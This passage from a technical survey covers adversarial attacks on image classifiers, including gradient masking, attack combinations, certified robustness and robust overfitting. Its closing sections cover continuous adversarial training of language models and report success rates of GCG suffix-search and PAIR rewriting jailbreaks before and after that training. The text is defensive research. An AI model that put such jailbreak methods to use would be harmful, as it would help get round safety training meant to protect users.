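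The regret argument is the part most likely to hold outside the lazy regime. It requires that the loss be close to convex along the path of training and that a robust network exist near the starting weights. Extreme width is one way to guarantee both conditions, and a linear model meets the first at any size. The newer theorems rely mainly on assumptions about the data rather than on width. None of them covers a deep ReLU network of ordinary width trained with PGD on photographs.

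## Experiments on how close practical attacks come to the worst case

When nobody can solve a network's inner maximization exactly, experiments can only bound the worst-case loss from below and above. Any attack gives a lower bound. An upper bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted input has a loss above a stated value.

Most experiments count errors instead of measuring the loss, which reverses the direction of the bounds. Let worst-case accuracy be the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. Then

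$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

These figures only loosely constrain the loss. With ten classes, the cross-entropy is at least 0.693 for an error and at most ln 10 ≈ 2.303 for a certified correct answer.

The earlier width-three network shows that the bounds can be far apart. At ρ = 0.025, its worst-case loss is 0.5. An attack that follows the gradient gives a lower bound of 0, and the network's steepest slope of 100 gives an upper bound of 2.5. Here the attack is weak and the certificate is loose, but someone who knew only the two bounds couldn't tell whether the gap came from one or both.

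### 100,000 random starts

Mądry and colleagues tested PGD on five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, using networks with standard and adversarial training. For each image and network, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around the image and let each run continue until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image and network formed a tight cluster with no extreme outliers.

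The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball are expected to be. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

They acknowledged that there could be isolated maxima with a much higher loss. If a fraction q of the starting points leads to such a maximum, all N runs miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. With 100,000 runs, the chance of finding it reaches 95% only if q is at least 0.00003. Restarts would work very well on the width-three network, where 30% of the starting points within 0.025 of the input 0 lead to the spike. But in 784 dimensions, a cube half as wide as the permitted one fills only about 10⁻²³⁶ of its volume. The set of starting points that lead to a maximum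 can be much larger than the region of high loss around it, but this isn't guaranteed.

One run can also undercount errors even when the losses are tightly clustered. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after a single 40-step run and 89.3% after 20 restarts of 100 steps. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to cause an error.

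### A failure of PGD on MNIST

The same MNIST network is the clearest counterexample to the conjecture. Mądry and colleagues trained it with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and attacked it under ℓ2 limits, using 100 PGD steps. PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5. In an early version of their paper, they presented this as significant resistance to ℓ2 attacks, although they noted that changes of this size could confuse even a person.

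They withdrew that interpretation in a later version. A decision-based attack, which uses only the predicted class and not gradients, showed that the network was much more vulnerable. Such attacks typically start from an image that the network misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. The network was still more robust than one with standard training.

Mądry and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's first layer, which had learned to apply a threshold to pixel values. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron computes max(p − 0.3, 0), where p is the brightness of one pixel. If the pixel is black, an ℓ∞ attack with radius 0.3 can't make the neuron's output positive, so the threshold defends against the attacks used in training. An ℓ2 attack with radius 4.5 could turn 20 black pixels white, which puts each of them well above the threshold. But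 the neuron's slope is zero at p = 0, so the gradient doesn't lead PGD to brighten those pixels. A random start helps little, because a random change of length 4.5 alters a typical pixel by only 0.16 and lifts about 3% of black pixels above 0.3.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient doesn't lead to them. The flat scores that stalled the first attack by Biggio and colleagues had the same effect.

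Some simple checks can reveal gradient masking. If an attack without gradients does better than one with full access to them, the gradient attack has failed. Accuracy should also collapse at very large radii. A change of length 14 is enough to turn any MNIST image uniformly grey, and no classifier can get many more than a tenth of the images right when they all look the same. If accuracy under an attack is much higher than that at this radius, the attack has failed.

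### Searching for the nearest error

Many ℓ2 attacks look for the shortest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss at a fixed radius. A single run on each image then gives an estimate of accuracy at every radius. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which became the standard for ℓ2, minimizes

$$\|\tilde x-x\|_2^2+C\,\max\Big(Z_y(\tilde x)-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i(\tilde x),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before conversion to probabilities and y is the correct class. The second term falls as the best wrong class catches up with the correct one. With κ = 0, it stops falling at the decision boundary, and a larger κ asks for a more confident error. Using scores avoids the tiny slopes that cross-entropy has when the network is very confident.

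The constant C is difficult to choose. For the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and an input at distance 1 from the boundary, a move of length t towards the boundary gives the objective t² + C·max(5 − 5t, 0), where the margin is the difference between two scores. With C = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0.5, where the classifier is still right. Any C of at least 0.4 gives t = 1, which is on the boundary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) report in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best C for an MNIST network ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image. The attack therefore tries nine values of C for each image, with up to 10,000 steps each.

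Rony and colleagues avoid this search by controlling the length of the change directly. Each step of their attack, DDN, does the following:

1. Add a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the cross-entropy fastest.
2. Reduce the target length by 5% if the current image already causes an error, or increase it by 5% if it doesn't.
3. Rescale the whole change to the target length and clip the pixels to their permitted range.

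DDN keeps the shortest change that caused an error. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, DDN with 100 steps took 4.7 seconds and gave an average length of 0.150, while the full Carlini–Wagner attack took about 30 minutes and gave 0.154. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN with 1,000 steps took under two hours and averaged 0.362, while Carlini–Wagner took over 35 hours and averaged 0.469. Carlini–Wagner, the leading ℓ2 attack of the time, was therefore producing changes on ImageNet that were on average at least about 30% longer than necessary.

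Rony and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The table shows the network's remaining accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. DeepFool is an older attack that repeatedly approximates the network with a linear one and moves the input to the approximate decision boundary.

| Attack | Standard training | Network of Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8% | 93.1% |
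| Carlini–Wagner | 42.1% | 73.0% |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 45.2% | 69.9% |
| Shortest change from any of the three | 40.8% | 67.3% |

At radius 2, the combined attacks reduced accuracy to 38.6%, although PGD had found almost no adversarial examples at radius 4.5. All three attacks use gradients, so this result contradicts the conjecture about PGD, at least under ℓ2 limits, and shows that the masking was only partial. DDN's steps start at length 1, compared with about 0.11 for PGD at radius 4.5, and these longer steps may have carried some pixels past their thresholds.

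Carlini–Wagner was the stronger attack on the standard network, and DDN was stronger on the adversarially trained one, so the best attack for one network may be a poor choice for another. On both networks, combining the two attacks worked better than using either alone.

### AutoAttack and its successors

AutoAttack applies this idea with a fixed sequence of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between scores. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square, changes random square patches and uses no gradients, which gives some protection against gradient masking. AutoAttack became the standard for robustness leaderboards, but its results don't show how much it misses.

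Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared it with larger combinations of attacks on 30 robust networks. They ran a pool of attacks, including DDN, on 1,000 images per network. They used a greedy algorithm on 17 of the networks to decide how to divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks, and kept the other 13 for testing. Each forward or backward pass counted as one query.

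On all 13 test networks, the ℓ2 attack combinations reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack, even with 4,000 queries per image compared with AutoAttack's maximum of about 7,000. With 12,000 queries, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower on average.

The results behind that average differ widely between networks. The table groups the individual ℓ2 results by how the networks were trained and covers the two largest groups on CIFAR-10 and all ten ImageNet networks. The ℓ2 radius is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

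| Networks | Under AutoAttack | Combination, 4,000 queries | Combination, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four trained under ℓ2 limits | 73.5% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10, twelve trained under ℓ∞ limits | 60.1% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet, ten trained under ℓ∞ limits | 16.2% | 14.8% | 14.0% |

On the networks trained under ℓ2 limits, all the results with 12,000 queries are within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The largest difference is on an ImageNet network trained under ℓ∞ limits, where AutoAttack left 20.3% and the combination left 15.5%. As with the MNIST network, ℓ2 attacks were least reliable on networks trained against a different kind of attack. The ImageNet networks also have much larger inputs, which may make the search harder.

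Close agreement between attacks suggests, but doesn't prove, that they have found the worst case. Scionis and colleagues score each attack with a measure from *AttackBench* (2024). The measure compares the attack's results over all radii with the best result that any attack in the pool found for each image. Their 12,000-query ℓ2 combinations averaged 99.6% on the test networks, but even 100% would mean only that no other attack in the pool did better. Every attack in the pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the pool can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

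### Exact and relaxed verification

Exact verification settles the question for one input by finding either an error or a proof that there is none. A common method is to write the network as a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron whose total z lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU output h satisfies

$$h\ge0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le u\,a,\quad h\le z-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

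These conditions force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. An ℓ2 limit also requires a quadratic constraint for the ball. The solver may have to consider both values of a for every neuron that can switch, so the method is practical only for small networks.

Suppose a program can always either prove that no change within a given distance causes an error or find a change that does. It could then be used to find the distance to the nearest error by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Ten calls to the program narrow a range of length 1 to about 0.001. Comparing the distance to the nearest error with the length of an attack's change would show how far the attack is from optimal, but for large networks the calls take too much computation.

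Larger networks therefore need relaxed methods, which are much looser under ℓ2 limits than under ℓ∞ limits. Many of them keep a separate lower and upper bound for each neuron, which replaces a ball of possible values with a box that contains it. Suppose the inputs to 100 ReLUs can take any values in a ball of radius 1 around zero. The sum of the outputs is then at most 10. If each input could vary independently between −1 and 1, the sum could reach 100. These errors accumulate from layer to layer.

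*SDP-CROWN* (2025) reduces this loss by also tracking a ball or an ellipsoid. It considerably narrowed the gap to the PGD bound on networks trained to keep their outputs from changing quickly. However, the ellipsoid's axes must line up with the individual neurons, and multiplying by a layer's weights usually tilts it. The method must then enclose the tilted ellipsoid in an upright one, which can be far too large on ordinary networks.

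Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted shape. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, they report certified accuracy gains of 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, apparently in percentage points. Splitting the problem into cases raised the gains to between 27% and 63.5%. The networks did not change, so the whole gain came from removing slack in the earlier certificates. On these networks, a wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy had been poor evidence that attacks were missing errors.

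### Networks designed for certification

A developer can also make a network easier to certify by limiting how fast its output can change. If a change of length t in the input can never change the vector of scores by more than Lt, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·Lt. The prediction is therefore safe within the ℓ2 radius

$$\frac{Z_{\text{top}}(x)-Z_{\text{second}}(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

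With L = 1 and a lead of 0.7, this radius is 0.495. Computing it takes only one pass through the network, but L must be known, and it must be small for the radius to be useful. With L = 790,000, the product of layer bounds mentioned earlier for AlexNet, even a lead of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009. Brau and colleagues describe how to build networks from layers that each have L = 1, so that the whole network does too. They also point out that a prediction can be stable within the radius and still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only inputs that the network also classifies correctly.

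*LipNeXt* (2026) gives the following figures for earlier networks of this type.

| Dataset and network | Unmodified images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL X-Large | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL X-Large | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

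The new LipNeXt networks improve on all of these except AOL's 49.0% on CIFAR-10.

Randomized smoothing offers another ℓ2 certificate and works with any classifier. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the classifier predicts most often. If that class has probability at least p > 1/2 under the noise, the majority prediction can't change within the radius

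$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee is only statistical. Even if the network assigns the same class to all 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius one can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius for that σ only to 2.2. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so it can't be used to measure how much PGD misses when it attacks the original network.

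### The size of the gap

On CIFAR-10, the highest accuracy under attack in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues is 77.1%, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The highest certified accuracy in the LipNeXt comparison is 49.0%, at a smaller radius of 108/255 ≈ 0.42. These figures come from different networks, so the worst-case accuracy of either network does not have to lie between them.

Part of the difference is a real loss of accuracy, since AOL classifies only 71.6% of unmodified images correctly. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found a similar loss when they trained networks for certification with convex relaxations. On Tiny ImageNet, those networks had error rates up to 20 percentage points higher than adversarially trained networks under the same attacks, even with an ℓ2 radius of only 5/255. The researchers kept their ℓ2 radii small because relaxation-based training failed at larger ones.

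For the network with 77.1%, AutoAttack and all three new combinations gave the same figure. This agreement makes a large undiscovered weakness at this radius less likely, but only a certificate for the same network could rule one out.

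## Experiments comparing standard and robust training loss

Practical attacks can miss the worst point, so the robust losses below may be too low and the robust accuracies too high. Mądry and colleagues measured standard and robust training loss on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They used a "simple" residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide, and trained each on unmodified images, on images attacked with one-step FGSM, and on images attacked with seven steps of PGD. The loss in the table is the final cross-entropy on the kind of images the network trained on, and the accuracies are for test images.

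| Training images | Network | Training loss | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Simple | 0.00357 | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Unmodified | Wide | 0.00371 | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Simple | 0.0115 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 0.00557 | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Simple | 1.11 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 0.0218 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

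### What extra capacity achieves

The simple network fits the unmodified images almost perfectly, and widening it doesn't lower the standard training loss. On PGD images, widening reduces the cross-entropy by a factor of 51, from 1.11 to 0.0218, which raises the typical probability of the correct class from 33% to 98%. The simple network therefore has enough capacity to fit the images but not the regions around them, which agrees with the direction of Gao and colleagues' capacity bound.

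Most of this improvement does not carry over to new images. A loss of 0.0218 means the training attack causes errors on at most about 3% of the training images. The same seven-step attack causes errors on 50% of the test images. Widening the network raised test accuracy under the stronger 20-step attack by only 2.1 percentage points.

Very small networks may fail to learn under adversarial training. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two convolutional layers (2 and 4 filters) and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks that could learn the digits by standard training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. A constant prediction is useless for classification, but no attack can change it. If the network always gives all ten classes equal probability, its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.303 with or without an attack.

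Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found that a similar MNIST network's accuracy on attacked training images rose abruptly with size, from 11.7% at eight times the smallest size to 99.3% at twelve times. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy rose gradually, from 64.2% at relative width 1 to 79.8% at width 2, 97.4% at width 5 and 99.6% at width 10.

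### A low loss against a weak attack

The FGSM rows show that a low robust training loss can be misleading. The wide network's loss of 0.00557 is close to the standard training loss, and its accuracy under FGSM is 95.1%. Under PGD, it misclassifies every test image and does worse than the network with standard training.

Even without the PGD test, the FGSM results suggest a weak adversary, because the wide network is more accurate on attacked images than on unmodified ones (90.3%). Mądry and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to "label leaking". FGSM computes each change from the correct label, and the changes vary so little that the network can learn to recognise them. They note that at smaller radii the loss is often nearly linear around an image, so FGSM finds points close to those that PGD finds and is a reasonable training adversary.

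### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, developers usually train for as long as they can, because the test error rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this habit is harmful in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, training for 200 epochs and dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. The error on attacked test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling.

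They found the same pattern, which they call robust overfitting, on four image datasets and under both norms. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs. In the table, "best" refers to the epoch with the lowest test error under attack, and "final" refers to the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset and limit | Error under attack, best | Error under attack, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
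|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
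| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

The ImageNet experiments continued training published networks that were already robust. The ℓ2 radius is reported inconsistently, as 76/255, 128/255 and 3. A radius of 3 is the most plausible, because each step of the training attack had length 0.5, which is longer than 76/255 and almost exactly 128/255.

On the smaller datasets, the ℓ2 attack took ten steps of 15/255, for a total of 150/255. That isn't enough to cross a ball of diameter 256/255, so the ℓ2 error rates on these datasets may be somewhat too low. The attack stays the same throughout training, so this doesn't explain why the error rates rise.

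With robust overfitting, the network resists the attack on training images but not on test images, so no check on the training set can reveal it. A stronger attack on the training images does, however, expose the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training.

### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the epoch with the lowest error under attack on unseen images. Choosing that epoch by test error would make the reported error too low, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images held out from the training set. With a smaller network, this gave a test error under attack of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch with the lowest test error.

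Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD training. TRADES had reported an error of 43.4% under a 20-step attack, which people regarded as a substantial improvement. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best epoch, the same type of network had an error of 42.3% under the same attack. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%.

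The usual remedies for overfitting helped less. The final error under attack was 55.2% with the best squared weight penalty, 49.1% with mixup (training on blends of pairs of images), and 48.8% with cutout (hiding a random patch of each image). Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best epochs were worse. Wider networks had lower errors, but the gap between the best and final epochs remained.

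Adding more data was the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered the best error under attack to 40.2%. The error still fluctuated by several points between epochs late in training and averaged 47.1% at the end, so a developer would still need a validation set to choose a good epoch.

### Why robustness on the training images does not carry over

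One explanation is that robust learning needs more examples than standard learning. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises theoretical work showing that it can require far more labelled data, even in simple models of the data. This is consistent with extra images helping, but it doesn't explain why a network that was more robust at epoch 100 later got worse.

Li and Li explain the decline as memorization. They start with an ordinary classifier f_clean that is accurate but not robust, and change its answers only near the training inputs:

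$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \rho \text{ of a training input } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier makes no errors on the training set under attack. On new images, it is as accurate as f_clean and as vulnerable to attack. It resembles the function f* in the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which also fits only the areas around the training inputs.

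Li and Li prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, a ReLU network needs roughly nd extra weights to memorize the training set in this way, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. For some data distributions, a classifier that is robust on new inputs needs a number of weights exponential in d. Memorization can therefore reach a low robust training loss with far fewer weights. The exponential bound is a worst case, however, and photographs may require fewer.

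They also show how gradient descent can lead a network to memorize noise. In their model, each image has one patch with a signal whose sign gives the class, and the other patches contain random noise. The attack can remove nearly all of the signal but can't reverse its sign, so a robust classifier exists. The network first learns the signal, because the training loss also includes the unmodified images. Progress on the signal then stalls, because so little of it remains in the attacked images. With the cubic activation in their experiment, shrinking the signal from 10 to 0.1 divides its effect by a million. The network lowers the remaining loss by memorizing each training image's noise, which doesn't help it classify new images.

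A simulation with 20 training examples matched this prediction. The network classified every training example correctly under attack. On new examples, its accuracy was 98.5% without an attack and 17.5% with one. But Li and Li set the attack radius equal to the length of the signal, so the attack could erase the signal. Two examples with opposite labels and the same noise can then become identical, and no classifier can have an accuracy above 50% on new examples under attack. Part of the gap between accuracy on training examples and on new examples under attack is therefore due to the size of the attack rather than overfitting.

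The results on real images partly support the memorization account. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked test images that a network classified robustly at its best epoch but not at its last. The network still classified them correctly without an attack, but the decision boundary had moved closer to them. Rice and colleagues' results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 look similar, since the standard error fell slightly while the error under attack rose. On ImageNet, however, overfitting sharply raised both errors.

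The radius also affects robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found it to be much milder on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 than at larger radii. This may help explain why the error under attack rose by only 2.7 points in the ℓ2 experiment on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.2 in the ℓ∞ experiment. The ℓ2 radius was about 0.5, whereas the ℓ∞ limit allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. The ℓ∞ experiment also used a wider network, so the radius may not be the only cause.

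According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), limiting the average perturbation, as Sinha and colleagues did, doesn't prevent robust overfitting, mainly because it doesn't account for the error from having a finite sample.

### The cost in standard accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unmodified images. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, PGD training lowered the simple network's standard accuracy by 13.3 points, from 92.7% to 79.4%. The wide network lost 7.9 points and was slightly more robust than the simple one, so extra capacity reduced the trade-off between standard accuracy and robustness.

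A loss of standard accuracy doesn't always come with a gain in robustness. FGSM training lowered the wide network's standard accuracy by 4.9 points and left it with no resistance to PGD. Early stopping, however, greatly improves robustness with little loss of standard accuracy. In the ℓ∞ experiment on CIFAR-10, the network from the best epoch had 8.2 points less error under attack than the final network and only 0.5 points more standard error.

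If the classes are more than twice the radius apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Li and Li assume this separation and cite evidence that real image collections have it. Under this assumption, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness would come from limited data, limited networks or the training method. The effect of network width fits this explanation, as does the 6.5-point reduction in error under attack that Rice and colleagues obtained with extra images. Their result concerns only robustness, so it is weaker evidence that more data reduces the loss of standard accuracy.

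### Recent results under ℓ2 limits

Rice and colleagues' best ℓ2 network for CIFAR-10 had 71.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD at radius 128/255. In a 2026 comparison, Scionis and colleagues reported 77.1% at nearly the same radius, 0.5, under AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack is stronger than ten-step PGD, the real improvement is probably larger than 5.5 points.

ImageNet results are harder to compare. The best ℓ2 network in Rice and colleagues' experiments had 37.0% accuracy under attack, probably at radius 3. The networks that Scionis and colleagues tested averaged only 16.2% at radius 3, but they were all trained under ℓ∞ limits, so the average is a poor guide to what ℓ2 training can now achieve. A change of length 3 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph alters each pixel value by about 2/255, close to the figure for radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

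### Perturbing the embeddings of language models

A language model's input is text, which can't change by small amounts. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Attackers who write "jailbreak" prompts, which get a model to comply with harmful requests, have to search through discrete tokens, and this search is too slow to repeat at every training step. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues introduced continuous adversarial training, which uses PGD to perturb the embeddings instead.

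For a prompt of L tokens with embeddings e₁, …, e_L, the perturbation set is

$$\{(e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_L+\delta_L):\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every } i\}$$

The adversary can perturb each token's embedding within its own ℓ2 ball of radius ε, so the total perturbation across L tokens can have length up to ε√L. With ε = 0.05 and 100 tokens, that is 0.5. The perturbed embeddings don't have to stay in a permitted set like 𝒳, and they usually don't correspond to any text. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations of a later layer.

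Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the training objective. Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful response h and a safe response s. With E(x) for the embeddings of x, and u and v for an ordinary instruction and its answer, training minimizes

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\log\frac{p(s\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p(h\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\;-\;\mathbb{E}\log p(v\mid u)$$

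where δ* is the allowed perturbation that makes h most probable. The second term preserves the model's usefulness.

This objective differs from the worst-case robust training loss in two ways. First, the adversary maximizes the probability of h, but the loss also depends on the probability of s, so even an exact δ* may not give the highest loss. Second, the loss has no lower limit, because log p(h) can keep falling. Fu and Wang therefore cut off the loss below a threshold to avoid over-optimizing it.

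They trained six models with ε = 0.05 and tested them on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts each. The table gives results before and after training for two of their six attacks. GCG searches for tokens to add to the end of a request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite it. The win rate, which measures usefulness, is the share of ordinary answers that a judge model preferred to those of an older reference model, adjusted for length.

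| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

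Training took less than 17 minutes per model. The protection against prompts with extra tokens or entirely new wording is surprising, because these prompts lie outside the perturbation set. Training often severely reduced performance on ordinary tasks, especially for Mistral, which became much worse than the reference model.

To explain the protection, Fu and Wang analyse a simplified linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error under attacks on the original inputs. One term in the bound shrinks as the embedding radius ε grows, but the bound also depends on the trained embedding matrix, which changes with ε, so it doesn't establish that a larger radius always lowers the error. The analysis extends to real language models only by analogy.

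Because of the bound, they added a penalty that keeps the singular values of the embedding matrix close together. These values measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. They report a better balance between safety and usefulness. For Vicuna, the win rate after training rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, while GCG success rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But for Llama-3, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. They also reduced the weight α on the safety term from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added the penalty, which could by itself make a model more useful, so their results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

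*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks on actual tokens to the continuous ones and takes about as long to run as continuous attacks alone.

### Measuring the loss of a language model under attack

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports the robust loss itself, which jailbreak success rates don't measure. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million weights, on a billion tokens of web text, once normally and six times with a mixture of the standard loss and the loss under a ten-step PGD attack. On text the models had not trained on, the attack raised the normally trained model's loss by 1.642 and the most robust model's by 0.362. These increases correspond to dividing the typical probability of the correct next token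 by 5.2 and 1.4, respectively.

Elimadi set the radius to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the token embeddings. When training can also change the embeddings, a relative radius prevents it from lowering the robust loss just by making them longer. With a fixed radius, a model could make its embeddings ten times as long and the next layer's weights a tenth as large. If that layer is linear, the model's outputs would stay the same and a perturbation of fixed length would have only a tenth of the effect, but the model would be no more robust to changes in proportion to the embeddings.

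Robust training reduced performance more on one task than on another. On a test of working out which of two people a sentence refers to, accuracy was 99.6% for the standard model and 99.4% for the most robust one. On a test of completing a date range with a later year, the score (the probability of valid years minus that of invalid years) fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

One-step training failed here too. In an earlier attempt to train from scratch, Elimadi got a loss of 1.20 under the one-step attack used in training and 24.70 under ten-step PGD, which is far worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens. A loss of 1.20 is well below what models of this size normally reach on unmodified web text, so the perturbations may have leaked the correct next token, much as FGSM leaked labels on CIFAR-10.

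Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces each model's behaviour on the two-person test. To reproduce 95% of that behaviour, the most robust model needed at most 2,000 of its 32,491 connections, while the normal model needed between 8,000 and 16,000. At 85%, his search gave 1,000 for both models. He found the same pattern after training on a second collection of text, but only for this task and this small model.
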